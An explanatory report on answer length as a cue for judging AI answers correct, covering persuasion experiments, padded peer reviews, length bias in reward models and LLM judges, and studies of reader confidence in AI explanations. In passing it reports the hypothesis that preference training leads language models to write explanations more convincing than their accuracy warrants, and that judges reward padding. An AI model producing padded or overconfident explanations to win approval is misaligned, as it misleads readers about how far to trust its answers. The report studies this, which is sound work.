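# Answer length as a cue for judging AI answers correct

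## What it means to judge an answer by its length

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in fluent text whether or not the answer is right. Readers often have no quick way to check an answer, so they judge it by what they can see, including its length. Many people take a longer answer to be more accurate or more careful, a habit that persuasion researchers call the "length implies strength" rule. This habit can lead readers to believe wrong answers. LLMs can also learn to favor longer answers, because developers train them partly on people's choices between answers.

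Suppose someone asks two AI systems, "What is the capital of Australia?" One replies "Sydney". The other replies that the capital is Sydney, that the city lies on the coast of New South Wales and has more than five million inhabitants, that the federal government has sat there since 1901, and that Sydney is therefore the capital. Both are wrong, since the capital is Canberra. The longer answer adds two true facts about Sydney, a false claim about the government and a repetition of the conclusion. These additions don't make the answer more correct, but they look like reasons to a reader who knows little about Australia.

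### Length, padding and elaboration

Length means the number of words, characters or tokens in an answer or explanation. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model handles as one unit. Padding means added words that carry no new information relevant to the question, such as the repeated conclusion about Sydney. Elaboration means added reasons, steps or details, which may be true or false. The claim about the federal government is false elaboration. The population figure is harder to classify. It is true and new but has no bearing on which city is the capital, though a reader who assumes that capitals are big cities may treat it as a reason.

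Many measures of wordiness do not separate padding from elaboration. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, include the question about Australia's capital in a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and they count the characters a model writes beyond it. If that answer is "Canberra", the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 extra characters. A restated question or an opening "Great question!" counts the same as an extra fact. By design, the count also does not measure correctness, so the wrong answer "Sydney" would score zero, the best possible score.

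Human ratings can have the same limits. Under the rating guide of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly released collection of people's judgements on AI answers, annotators score each answer from succinct (1) to verbose (5). An answer can be rated verbose because it repeats itself or because it is rich in detail, and a false answer can still be rated succinct. The score describes how long an answer is for the request it meets, but not what the extra words contain.

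### Testing length alone

Experimenters who need longer answers usually ask a language model to write them, and the model then changes more than the word count. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain its answers to multiple-choice questions. They told it to use as few words as possible for short explanations and gave no instruction on length for long ones. The median length was 34 words for the short explanations and 115 for the long ones.

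In one of the questions, a moving cart hits a cart at rest and sticks to it, and the model has to identify what the two carts then have in common. It correctly answers velocity, but its short, confident explanation relies on the false claim that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve momentum). In the long version, it explains that carts stuck together have the same final velocity, adds that their kinetic energies and momenta differ because their masses do, and repeats the conclusion. A reader who finds the long version more convincing may be responding to its length or to its better physics.

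A test of length alone therefore has to vary only the padding. The question, the final answer, the relevant claims, whether those claims are true, and how sure the wording sounds must all stay the same. Steyvers and colleagues combined each of three levels of stated confidence with each of three lengths, so that they could compare long and short explanations that sounded equally sure. However, the reasons given in those explanations still varied with length.

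Instructions for lengthening text often don't control the quality of the reasoning. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for example, prompts a language model to make a solution at least two to three times longer, with more explanation, thorough detail at each step and additional context, "while keeping the same answer". The reasoning can still improve or get worse.

People can check what a rewrite has changed. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in language models that grade other models' answers, six graduate students in computer science examined 250 pairs of original and wordier answers, with three students rating each pair. They rated whether the wordier version preserved the original's facts without distortion or invention, and whether it kept all the key points. These checks are good at catching rewrites that damage an answer but worse at catching rewrites that improve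 it, since one that keeps every fact and adds a true and helpful reason could pass both.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses language models as judges, and tests them on two sorts of answer pairs. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer answer adds detail without new factual content. In the truncation pairs, the shorter answer has lost content, so the longer one is more complete. A judge that favours length and a judge that recognises completeness will both choose the longer answer in a truncation pair, so only the expansion pairs can tell them apart. All four models picked the complete answer in at least 88% of truncation pairs, but in the expansion pairs three leaned towards the longer answer, while Claude leaned slightly away from it.

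Pure padding can read oddly, and a reader who meets the same point three times may become irritated or suspicious. That reaction could hide an effect that length has in more natural text. Elaborated answers are closer to what chatbots write, but experiments that use them leave it unclear whether readers responded to the amount of text or to the reasons in it.

### When length is a valid cue

A cue is a sign that a person uses to judge something they cannot see directly. The length cue is an answer's length, used as a sign that the answer is correct. It is valid if longer answers are more likely to be correct. Suppose that 60% of all answers from some source are right. If 60% of its long answers are also right, length does not help the reader judge them. If 70% of its long answers are right, a reader who cannot check the content does better to use length than to ignore it, but would be wrong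 to treat those answers as 90% certain.

Length bias is the tendency to score a longer answer higher, or believe it more, when it is no more correct and has no more useful content than a shorter one. In many experiments, researchers make right and wrong answers equally likely to be long, so length doesn't indicate correctness within the experiment. Participants don't know this, and some of the bias they show may come from relying on length, a habit that works fairly well elsewhere.

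The amount of specific detail in an answer can be a better cue to knowledge than its length. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people describe pictures from fields such as basketball or famous authors and then take a quiz on the same fields. People with higher quiz scores did not clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.10, statistically inconclusive), but they did make more specific statements, such as naming the person in the picture (a correlation of 0.45). Those who scored above 90% made about three times as many of these statements as those who scored below 50%.

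A second group of 160 people then picked the more knowledgeable of two writers. After reading one description by each writer, they were right 65% of the time. That is a respectable result for so little evidence, since chance is 50% and Bower and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 79%. One description credited Stephen King with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote. Evaluators who knew little about a field tended to count such false details in the writer's favour, and only the more knowledgeable ones marked them down. Because just 14% of the specific statements were false, giving credit for detail still usually helped. It would work less well with a source that gets more details wrong.

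Another reason to rely on one simple cue, from research on lying, is that people are bad at combining many. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge true and false alibi statements. Ratings from participants who could use any sign they liked sorted the statements correctly 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. When participants rated only how detailed a statement was, their ratings sorted 65 to 67% correctly. The choice of cue also mattered, as averted gaze separated liars from truth-tellers far less well than detail did in a later experiment with videos.

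Even a good cue like detail fails when a liar gives plenty of it. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers told to look for detail recognised a deceptive speaker 23% of the time, compared with 43% for observers without that instruction. The study used only one truthful and one deceptive interviewee, so the result may depend heavily on that one liar. Language models are generally a harder case, because they can supply detail on request as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and the amount of detail are likely to mislead people who read text from generative AI.

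### Measuring belief and judgement

In this report, a reader is a person deciding whether to believe an answer. Three measures describe how well readers do this, and one can improve while another gets worse. The wrong-answer acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that readers judge correct. False trust is the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. Discrimination is how well readers' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

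Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, a reader who becomes ten points more confident in every answer keeps the same AUC. That makes it useful for studying length, where the worry is that confidence rises for correct and wrong answers alike.

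To illustrate the measures, suppose that 60 of 100 AI answers are right and 40 are wrong, and that readers see each answer once with a short explanation and once with a long one.

| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 48 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 20 | 28 |
| Wrong-answer acceptance rate | 50% | 70% |
| False trust | 29% (20 of 68) | 34% (28 of 82) |
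| Correct judgements (of 100) | 68 | 66 |

A judgement is correct when the reader accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With short explanations, readers accepted 48 right answers and rejected 20 wrong ones, for 68 correct judgements. With long explanations, they accepted 54 right answers and rejected 12 wrong ones, for 66. Readers accepted 14 more answers when the explanations were long, but 6 of those were right and 8 were wrong, so their judgement did not improve. If "accept" counts as high confidence and "reject" as low, with ties counting half, the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

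Acceptance of right answers rose from 80% to 90%, and someone who looked only at that figure might have called the long explanations a success. False trust can also mislead on its own, because it depends on how often the AI errs. A reader who accepts every answer has a false trust of 40% here, but would have one of 5% with an AI that is wrong one time in twenty, without judging any better.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a real case in which two of the measures moved in opposite directions. Participants judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics exam problems. They saw either no explanation or one arguing that the answer was correct. With the explanation, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0%. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% to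 43.9%, because acceptance of right answers rose much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of about four points could easily be due to chance.

### Preference data and reward models

Other people rate AI answers, by scoring them or choosing between them, for research, for a ranking or to train a model. Developers use preference data, which record which of two answers a rater preferred, to train a reward model. The reward model gives any answer a score meant to reflect what raters would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well (a later section gives the formula). Preference data do not show whether a rater chose an answer for a true detail, a false one or its length. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that training on such choices makes language models write explanations that are more convincing than they should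 be.

Reward models do not always favour long text. *One Bias After Another* tested whether five of them would score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, scored the correct solution higher 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose. Researchers therefore need to measure both the direction and the size of the effect for each reward model.

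## Longer arguments and padded peer reviews written by people

Much of the evidence on length and persuasion is older than today's chatbots and comes from text that people wrote. In most of these experiments, researchers made a message longer by adding arguments, so they did not test length alone. A few researchers kept the arguments the same and changed the number of words, and one team padded peer reviews with text that added no useful information.

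### Three arguments or nine

In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo had undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a new campus policy, a comprehensive exam. The editorial gave three or nine strong or weak arguments, and the policy was of high or low personal relevance to the student (Catapano, 2023, *15 reasons you should read this article!*). *Top 10 reasons* quotes one of the strong arguments, that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams.

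When the policy mattered little to the students, they had little reason to read closely, and nine arguments persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. When it mattered a lot, nine strong arguments still persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains such results by two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person judges the conclusion by thinking through the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, a person relies on a simple cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. ("Elaboration" here means the reader's own thinking about a message, not added reasons or details.) Cues matter more when people are less motivated or less able to examine the arguments. Ability depends on factors such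 as prior knowledge, distraction and the clarity of the message, and a highly motivated person who lacks it may still have to rely on cues. Many people are in that position when they ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know. The theory also predicts that opinions formed from cues fade sooner and give way more easily to counterarguments than opinions formed from the arguments.

Part of the 1984 result follows from how Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, they call a message strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if those thoughts are mostly unfavourable. The communication scholar O'Keefe objected that, under this definition, researchers who found no difference between strong and weak arguments among careful readers would not conclude that the theory was wrong. The definition does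 not guarantee the finding that students with little at stake were more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three. Strength in this sense also does not depend on truth, so a false argument counts as strong if it wins over people who think about it.

More arguments can also persuade careful readers by giving them more to weigh. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read a message with two or six arguments. Those who expected to discuss its topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Catapano also describes a mock-jury study in which the prosecution and the defence each gave one, four or seven arguments. Participants leaned further towards whichever side gave more. The participants in these studies were not necessarily wrong to be swayed by more arguments, because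 seven separate arguments are often better grounds for a verdict than one.

### The same arguments in more words

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to testing length by keeping the number of arguments at three and varying the number of words in each. They proposed that if the compelling messages people encounter tend to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones, people may learn the rule that "length implies strength" and apply it without examining the content. The rule should then most affect people who know too little about a topic to judge the arguments.

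Wood and colleagues measured knowledge by giving 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two minutes to list things they had done about it. They put the 39 students with fewer than four entries in a low group, the 40 with more than six in a high group, and the other 41 in a middle group. One or two weeks later, each student read an invented interview with a biology graduate student who was not much in favour of preservation. His strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while his weak ones cited sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company. The arguments came in long versions, which averaged about 160 words each, and short versions, which averaged 83 words for strong arguments and 71 for weak ones.

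The students then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale, where a higher number meant less support for preservation and so more agreement with the interview. The averages below are adjusted for the opinions they gave in the first session.

| Entries listed | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few (39 students) | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Some (41 students) | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
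| Many (40 students) | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

In the low group, the students who knew least, the longer wording moved opinions by 1.33 points when the arguments were strong and by 1.65 when they were weak. The reported test statistic implies a large effect, roughly 0.8 standard deviations. In the high group the differences were only 0.06 and 0.17. The high group agreed more with strong arguments than with weak ones, while the low group showed no such preference. The highest average in the table came from the low group reading the long version of the weak arguments.

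Each of these averages comes from only 8 to 14 students, however. The effect of length within the low group was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups was not (p < .17). In a pretest, people who could list more entries also found the topic more involving (a correlation of 0.51), so the high group may have been less swayed by length partly because they cared more about the topic.

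The students' ratings of the interview don't quite fit the name of the rule. Students in all groups rated the strong arguments as more valid than the weak ones, but length had no detectable effect on these ratings, even in the low group, whose opinions it changed. Across the whole sample, students rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long, but the average rating rose only in the middle and high groups, whose opinions length did not detectably change. In the low group, the average was almost the same either way (for strong arguments, 10.73 out of 15 when long and 10.74 when short). The ratings therefore do not explain why length changed the low group's opinions.

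The long versions added a little detail, so the extra text was not pure padding. Pretest participants rated the two versions as similarly strong, which makes it less likely that the added detail explains the result.

### Arguments with more premises

Opinions on environmental policy have no correct answer, but Heit and Rotello (2012) used arguments that are either logically valid or invalid. In three experiments, people judged how plausible a conclusion about one category was, given premises about others. Longer arguments have more premises. An argument such as "Horses have property X, so cows have property X" is invalid because horses could have the property without cows having it, while "All mammals have property X, so cows have property X" is valid.

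Participants judged longer invalid arguments to be stronger and longer valid arguments to be weaker. The first judgement can be reasonable. For example, if horses, sheep and pigs all have a property, cows are more likely to have it too. The second is an error, because a valid argument already guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, and adding another premise cannot change that. Readers may overlook the decisive premise when there are others around it.

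Heit and Rotello warned some participants not to use length when judging plausibility, but they used it anyway. Others received the opposite instruction and did not follow it either. In another experiment, the arguments came from a reliable or an unreliable speaker. The speaker's reliability affected how accurately people judged the arguments and how readily they accepted them overall, but length had the same effects with both speakers. If this also applies to AI answers, telling users to ignore length, or that the system makes mistakes, may do little to weaken the length cue. It is uncertain whether it does apply, because a short list of premises in a logic task has little in common with a page of fluent explanation.

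### Padded peer reviews

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing length alone. The study used reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference whose participants review one another's papers. Journals and conferences sometimes have people rate peer reviews, either to reward careful reviewers or to find out whether a change to the process has improved reviewing.

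Longer reviews could earn higher ratings because they are better. In an earlier study of a computer vision conference, authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful. Another study found that accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. Neither correlation separates the effect of a review's length from the effect of its content.

Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random and lengthened it by hand, raising the average from 268 words to 755. They opened each section with a sentence that repeated its heading, and they repeated the summary of the paper in other sections. They also wrote out in prose the scores that the reviewer had already given by multiple choice, and copied in the paper's own abstract. In one review, they replaced the opening words of a criticism, "Training efficiency", with a sentence saying that the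 second con, in the reviewer's opinion, regarded the training efficiency, but kept the criticism itself the same.

The judges were 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen reviews as meta-reviewers. They worked in areas close to the papers, and none had seen the original reviews. Each judge received one paper with either the original review or the padded one, chosen at random, and rated the review's quality from 1 to 7. The researchers did not mention length. Padding raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.29, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good".

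Goldberg and colleagues compared every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original and counted how often the padded one scored higher, with ties counting half. The result is the probability that a random judge of the padded version gives a higher score than a random judge of the original. Like the AUC, it is 0.5 when there is no effect. The table shows this probability for overall quality and for four narrower ratings on a five-point scale.

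| Rating | Difference in average score | Probability that the padded review scores higher (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.56 | 0.64 (0.60–0.69) |
| Covers all required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 | 0.59 (0.54–0.64) |
| Understands the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) |

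The 124 meta-reviewers among the judges also preferred the padded versions, by 0.39 points, though with a wider interval (0.52 to 0.71). All these intervals describe variation between judges of the same ten reviews, not variation between reviews, so other reviews or another style of padding could give a larger or smaller effect.

Bias may not fully explain the high ratings for coverage. Judges had instructions to look for comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The original reviews gave some of these verdicts only as multiple-choice scores, which the padding turned into sentences. A judge who searched the text for a comment on soundness might have found one only in the padded version. Judges could similarly have taken a copied abstract as a sign that the reviewer had understood the paper. The higher ratings for support are harder to excuse, since the padding added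 no support for any of the reviewers' evaluations. The rating form may also have led judges to think about length, as one of its examples of the lowest score is "a short and dismissive review".

Goldberg and colleagues print two of the reviews in both versions. In one, the padded version also splits a dense paragraph of criticism into several shorter ones, which may have made it easier to follow. These are small departures from a test of length alone, since the criticisms, scores and recommendation stayed the same. The padding did not come from a language model, which might have improved the reasoning while adding words.

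The padding effect is about 40% as large as another bias in the same study. Authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews of similar length and quality that recommended rejecting it. The judges were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. They might have read more carefully if a prize had depended on the result.

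A judge who gives a padded review a 5 instead of a 4 thinks it is a better review, but may be no more convinced of its criticisms, such as that the paper's method is slow on large datasets. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, by contrast, length changed some students' opinions without changing their ratings of the arguments. Goldberg and colleagues did not ask whether judges believed the criticisms, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked readers how confident they were in AI answers with explanations of different lengths. Goldberg and colleagues also had no set of correct and incorrect reviews, so they could not measure a wrong-answer acceptance rate. Their result bears more directly on preference data, where raters judge the quality of whole answers and may reward padding in the same way.

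### More arguments and more suspicion

A long list of arguments can make readers question the writer's motives, which a padded review gives them little reason to do. In *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala report that more arguments make a source seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. In one of the paper's five experiments, described by Rinaldo in *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*, 475 people read an email giving either one or nine arguments for a ballot measure. Those who read nine thought the sender more expert, but also more eager to persuade them. These two impressions had opposite effects of about equal size, and nine arguments changed opinions about as much as one did.

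Catapano gives a fuller account of three experiments by the same group, in which the researchers asked about bias. In the first, 369 people saw an Instagram story that recommended a brand of iced coffee for three or nine reasons, drawn at random from a list of ten. Giving nine reasons made the user who posted the story seem more expert and more biased. It also slightly improved attitudes to the coffee but did not make people more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews also made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, but had no effect on attitudes, interest in the restaurant or the wish to hear more from the reviewer.

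A third experiment, with 969 people, varied the number of reviews one person posted of a restaurant from one to ten. Both impressions were already stronger with two reviews than with one. Most participants (84%) expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and on average they said 3.32 would seem like too many. Catapano concludes that people become suspicious when someone gives more arguments than is normal for the setting. Ten reviews of one restaurant by one person are more unusual than ten reasons in one essay, so the number at which suspicion begins will not apply to other kinds of text.

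These averages alone don't show that expertise and suspicion cancel out. The researchers randomly assigned the number of arguments but not the impressions people formed, so someone who already liked the sound of the coffee may have been quicker to call the user an expert. Bergman and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing what readers paid attention to. According to Rinaldo, nine arguments persuaded more than the short version when participants were told to listen to experts, and less when they were told to be wary of people with an agenda.

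Suspicion also seems to depend on whether the source has something to gain. Rinaldo describes a study of marketing claims by Shu and Carlson (2014), in which impressions of a product improved with each claim up to the third, and then scepticism grew. When the source had nothing to gain, further claims kept improving impressions. A reader who thinks a chatbot has no stake in the answer may therefore take a long list of reasons as a sign of expertise without becoming suspicious, though none of these experiments tested that.

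### Weak reasons next to strong ones

Extra arguments can also weaken a case without making anyone suspicious, if readers average the strength of the arguments instead of adding it up. An argument with some merit always raises the total, but it lowers the average if it is weaker than the rest. For example, if a reader rates two arguments 6 out of 7 each, adding a third rated 3 raises the total from 12 to 15 but lowers the average from 6 to 5.

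*Top 10 reasons* reports a result that fits averaging. People who tried to be as persuasive as possible added mildly favourable reasons to strong ones, and their audience found the longer message less persuasive than one with only the strong reasons. The added reasons were still decent, with an average importance rating of 5.70 in one check, against 6.15 for the strong ones. In the exam study, by contrast, the weak arguments were false or misleading and appeared without any strong ones.

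In the dilution effect, weak or irrelevant information reduces the influence of relevant information. TED's *How to make your arguments stronger* (2019) summarises a talk on it by psychologist Niro Sivanathan. In one experiment he describes, participants learned that two students, Tim and Tom, each studied 31 hours a week outside class. They also learned that Tom had a brother and two sisters, visited his grandparents, had once gone on a blind date and played pool every two months. Most participants expected Tim to have the higher grades, although the only relevant fact was the same for both.

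Sivanathan found the same pattern with drug warnings. People shown both major and minor side effects rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall than people shown only the major ones. They were also more willing to take the drug, even though their longer list included the same serious risks. A long AI answer to a medical question could have this effect if it lists one dangerous interaction among a dozen minor side effects.

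The judges gave the padded peer reviews higher scores, so dilution did not lower them. Repeating a point leaves the average strength of the points unchanged, which may be part of the reason the scores did not fall. It also means the judges must have responded to something other than average strength when they scored the padded versions higher.

### When length helped, did nothing or hurt

Length helped most when readers did not examine the content closely. Students examined it less closely when they knew little about the environment or had no stake in the exam policy. Knowledge alone did not prevent the effect. The NeurIPS judges reviewed for the conference, had relevant expertise and could consult the paper, but checking a review against a paper takes time, and nothing depended on their ratings. Readers seem to need both the knowledge to check the content and a reason to do so.

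For readers who do check, the effect depends on what the extra text contains. Adding strong arguments helped, and weak ones did harm, whether alone or alongside better ones. A large number of arguments is not harmful in itself. In three experiments by Ecker and colleagues, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, four to six counterarguments to a doubtful claim worked no worse than two. The subject also matters. In five studies, Pozharliev (2025), *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, found that listing more product attributes in a company's posts tended to help products bought for practical use more than those bought for pleasure.

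Length had little or no effect in the restaurant and ballot experiments, where longer arguments made the source seem more expert but also raised suspicion. These effects seem to offset each other only when the source has an apparent stake and readers find the amount of argument excessive. Both conditions are less likely with a chatbot, because its users are used to long answers and may see no motive behind them. These experiments therefore suggest that a long, wrong AI answer will be most convincing to people who cannot or do not check it, and that weak reasons in it will mainly put off people who check it.

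## Reader confidence in AI explanations of three lengths

Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models, with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In January 2025, the researchers' university announced that the study had appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). A preprint from a year earlier had found a much smaller effect.

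### Two experiments with three models

The later version has 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States who signed up through an online recruitment service. Each judged 40 answers from one of three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test set that runs from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions, typically in two words. In Experiment 1, participants saw the models' default explanations. In Experiment 2, they saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty.

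| Model | Questions | Answers correct | Participants (Experiments 1 and 2) | Median words, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 350 multiple-choice | 55% | 41 and 60 | 34 and 115 |
| PaLM 2 | 350 multiple-choice | 50% | 39 and 60 | 24 and 64 |
| GPT-4o | 336 trivia | 63% | 42 and 59 | 24 and 95 |

The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence ranged from low to high, which made wrong answers more common than usual. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions. All three models are old, and newer ones would get more of these questions right. That matters less here than in a test of the models, because the finding is about how readers respond to an explanation they can't easily check.

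For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four options and took the most probable option as its answer. For each trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities are the model's confidence, which participants never saw. The researchers then gave the model its answer and told it to write an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer.

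Because each model settled on its answer before it wrote the explanation, a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

### The calibration gap

With default explanations, readers thought the models were much more accurate than they were. Readers' average confidence was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for PaLM 2, about 22 and 25 points above the share of correct answers in the two question sets.

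Steyvers and colleagues measure such errors with the expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers that readers rate at 70% are correct. To calculate the ECE, the researchers sort the ratings into bands of similar confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average these differences with more weight for the fuller bands:

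ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of ratings in band m and N is the total number of ratings. Suppose readers are about 90% confident in 60 answers, half of which are correct, and about 60% confident in another 40, 55% of which are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26. For GPT-3.5's default explanations, the readers' ECE was 0.264, while the ECE of the model's own confidence was 0.104. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap.

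Readers were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, a difference called the discrimination gap. The models' own confidence separated the two fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of readers who saw the default explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

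One possible reason, covered in a later section, is that the models are trained on people's ratings. Steyvers and colleagues also conjecture that once a model has given an answer, it produces the text most likely to follow, which usually supports that answer. They compare this to how people think better of an option once they have chosen it.

### One answer at three lengths

Experiment 2 used nine styles of explanation, which combined three lengths with three levels of certainty. The researchers told the model to mention that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The long and short explanations gave reasons. The shortest explanations stated only the answer and the certainty, with a median length of nine words. Each participant saw a question only once, but across participants every question appeared about equally often in each of the nine styles.

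The table paraphrases GPT-3.5's "somewhat sure" and "not sure" explanations for the question about the colliding carts to show what changed along with the length. The correct answer is that the carts have the same velocity.

| Length | "Somewhat sure" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | The answer is velocity. | The answer is velocity. |
| Short | Velocity combines speed and direction. The carts stick together and move in the same direction, so they have the same velocity. | The carts may have different velocities before and after the collision because momentum is conserved. The correct answer is linear momentum. |
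| Long | The same points, then the law of conservation of momentum, the claim that equal velocities follow from it, and the conclusion again. | The carts may move in different directions, which is a reason for doubt. However, they stick together, so velocity is most likely the answer. |

The long "somewhat sure" explanation is about 190 words long, and the short one is about 50. Most of the extra text is repetition, but it also includes the mistaken claim that conservation of momentum makes the carts' velocities equal. Two carts that bounce apart also conserve momentum. The carts in this problem have the same velocity because they stick together, which is the reason given in the short version.

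In the "not sure" column, the short explanation contradicts itself by naming a different answer at the end. The long one begins with doubt but then supports velocity, so it gives the reader more reason to be confident.

### The effect of length on confidence

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report the comparisons between lengths as Bayes factors, which here measure how much more probable the data would be if length affected average confidence than if it did not. A value of 1 favours neither possibility. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for a difference, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one below 1/3 is moderate evidence that there is no difference.

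The Bayes factor for a difference in confidence between long and short explanations was 25, with the data from all three models combined. Someone who thought a difference as likely as not before the experiment should then consider it about 96% likely (25 to 1). The Bayes factor for a difference between short explanations and bare statements was above 100. That is stronger evidence of a difference, but the difference is less clearly due to length, because a bare statement gives no reason and readers may trust an answer more when it comes with one.

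The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a few words about certainty. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference in AUC as if there was one.

Both values are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, probably because the wording in Experiment 2 was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. Participants read "I am sure" above some answers that the model had rated only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and "I am not sure" above others that it had given a probability of nearly 1. Relying on the wording would therefore have made their judgments less accurate.

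A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect, and a small effect can have a large Bayes factor if there are enough data. Steyvers and colleagues plot the average confidence for each style but do not state the difference between long and short explanations in points. The Bayes factor allows a rough estimate. If the test compared each of the 179 participants' average rating for long explanations with their average for short ones, a Bayes factor of 25 implies that the average difference was about a quarter of its standard deviation across participants. If that standard deviation was 10 points, long explanations added two or three points of confidence.

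Certainty wording had a far larger effect than length. In the preprint *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), average confidence was 52% when GPT-3.5's explanation began with "not sure", compared with 77% for its default explanations. For PaLM 2, the figures were 48% and 75%. These differences come from comparing different groups of participants, but the later version of the paper found strong evidence for the same effect within groups. For each of the three models, the Bayes factors for "not sure" against "somewhat sure" and for "somewhat sure" against "sure" were above 100. If a long explanation opens with "I am not sure", readers will probably pay more attention to the opening than to the length.

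### The weaker result in the preprint

The preprint reports three experiments with 240 participants, 80 of whom took part in the one that varied length. They judged explanations from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 in two lengths; this experiment left out the bare statements. For GPT-3.5, length generally made no difference to confidence, with a Bayes factor below 1 at all three levels of stated certainty. For PaLM 2, longer explanations received higher confidence only when the stated certainty was "not sure", but the evidence for that difference was very strong, with a Bayes factor far above 100.

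If readers responded to length itself, the effect should have been at least as clear for GPT-3.5, whose long and short explanations differed more in length. They averaged 770 and 227 characters, compared with 441 and 123 for PaLM 2. Something in the content of PaLM 2's hesitant explanations may have mattered more. The "not sure" explanation of the carts shows one way this could happen, since its longer version opens with doubt about the answer but ends with a defense of it. However, that example came from GPT-3.5, for which the preprint found no effect.

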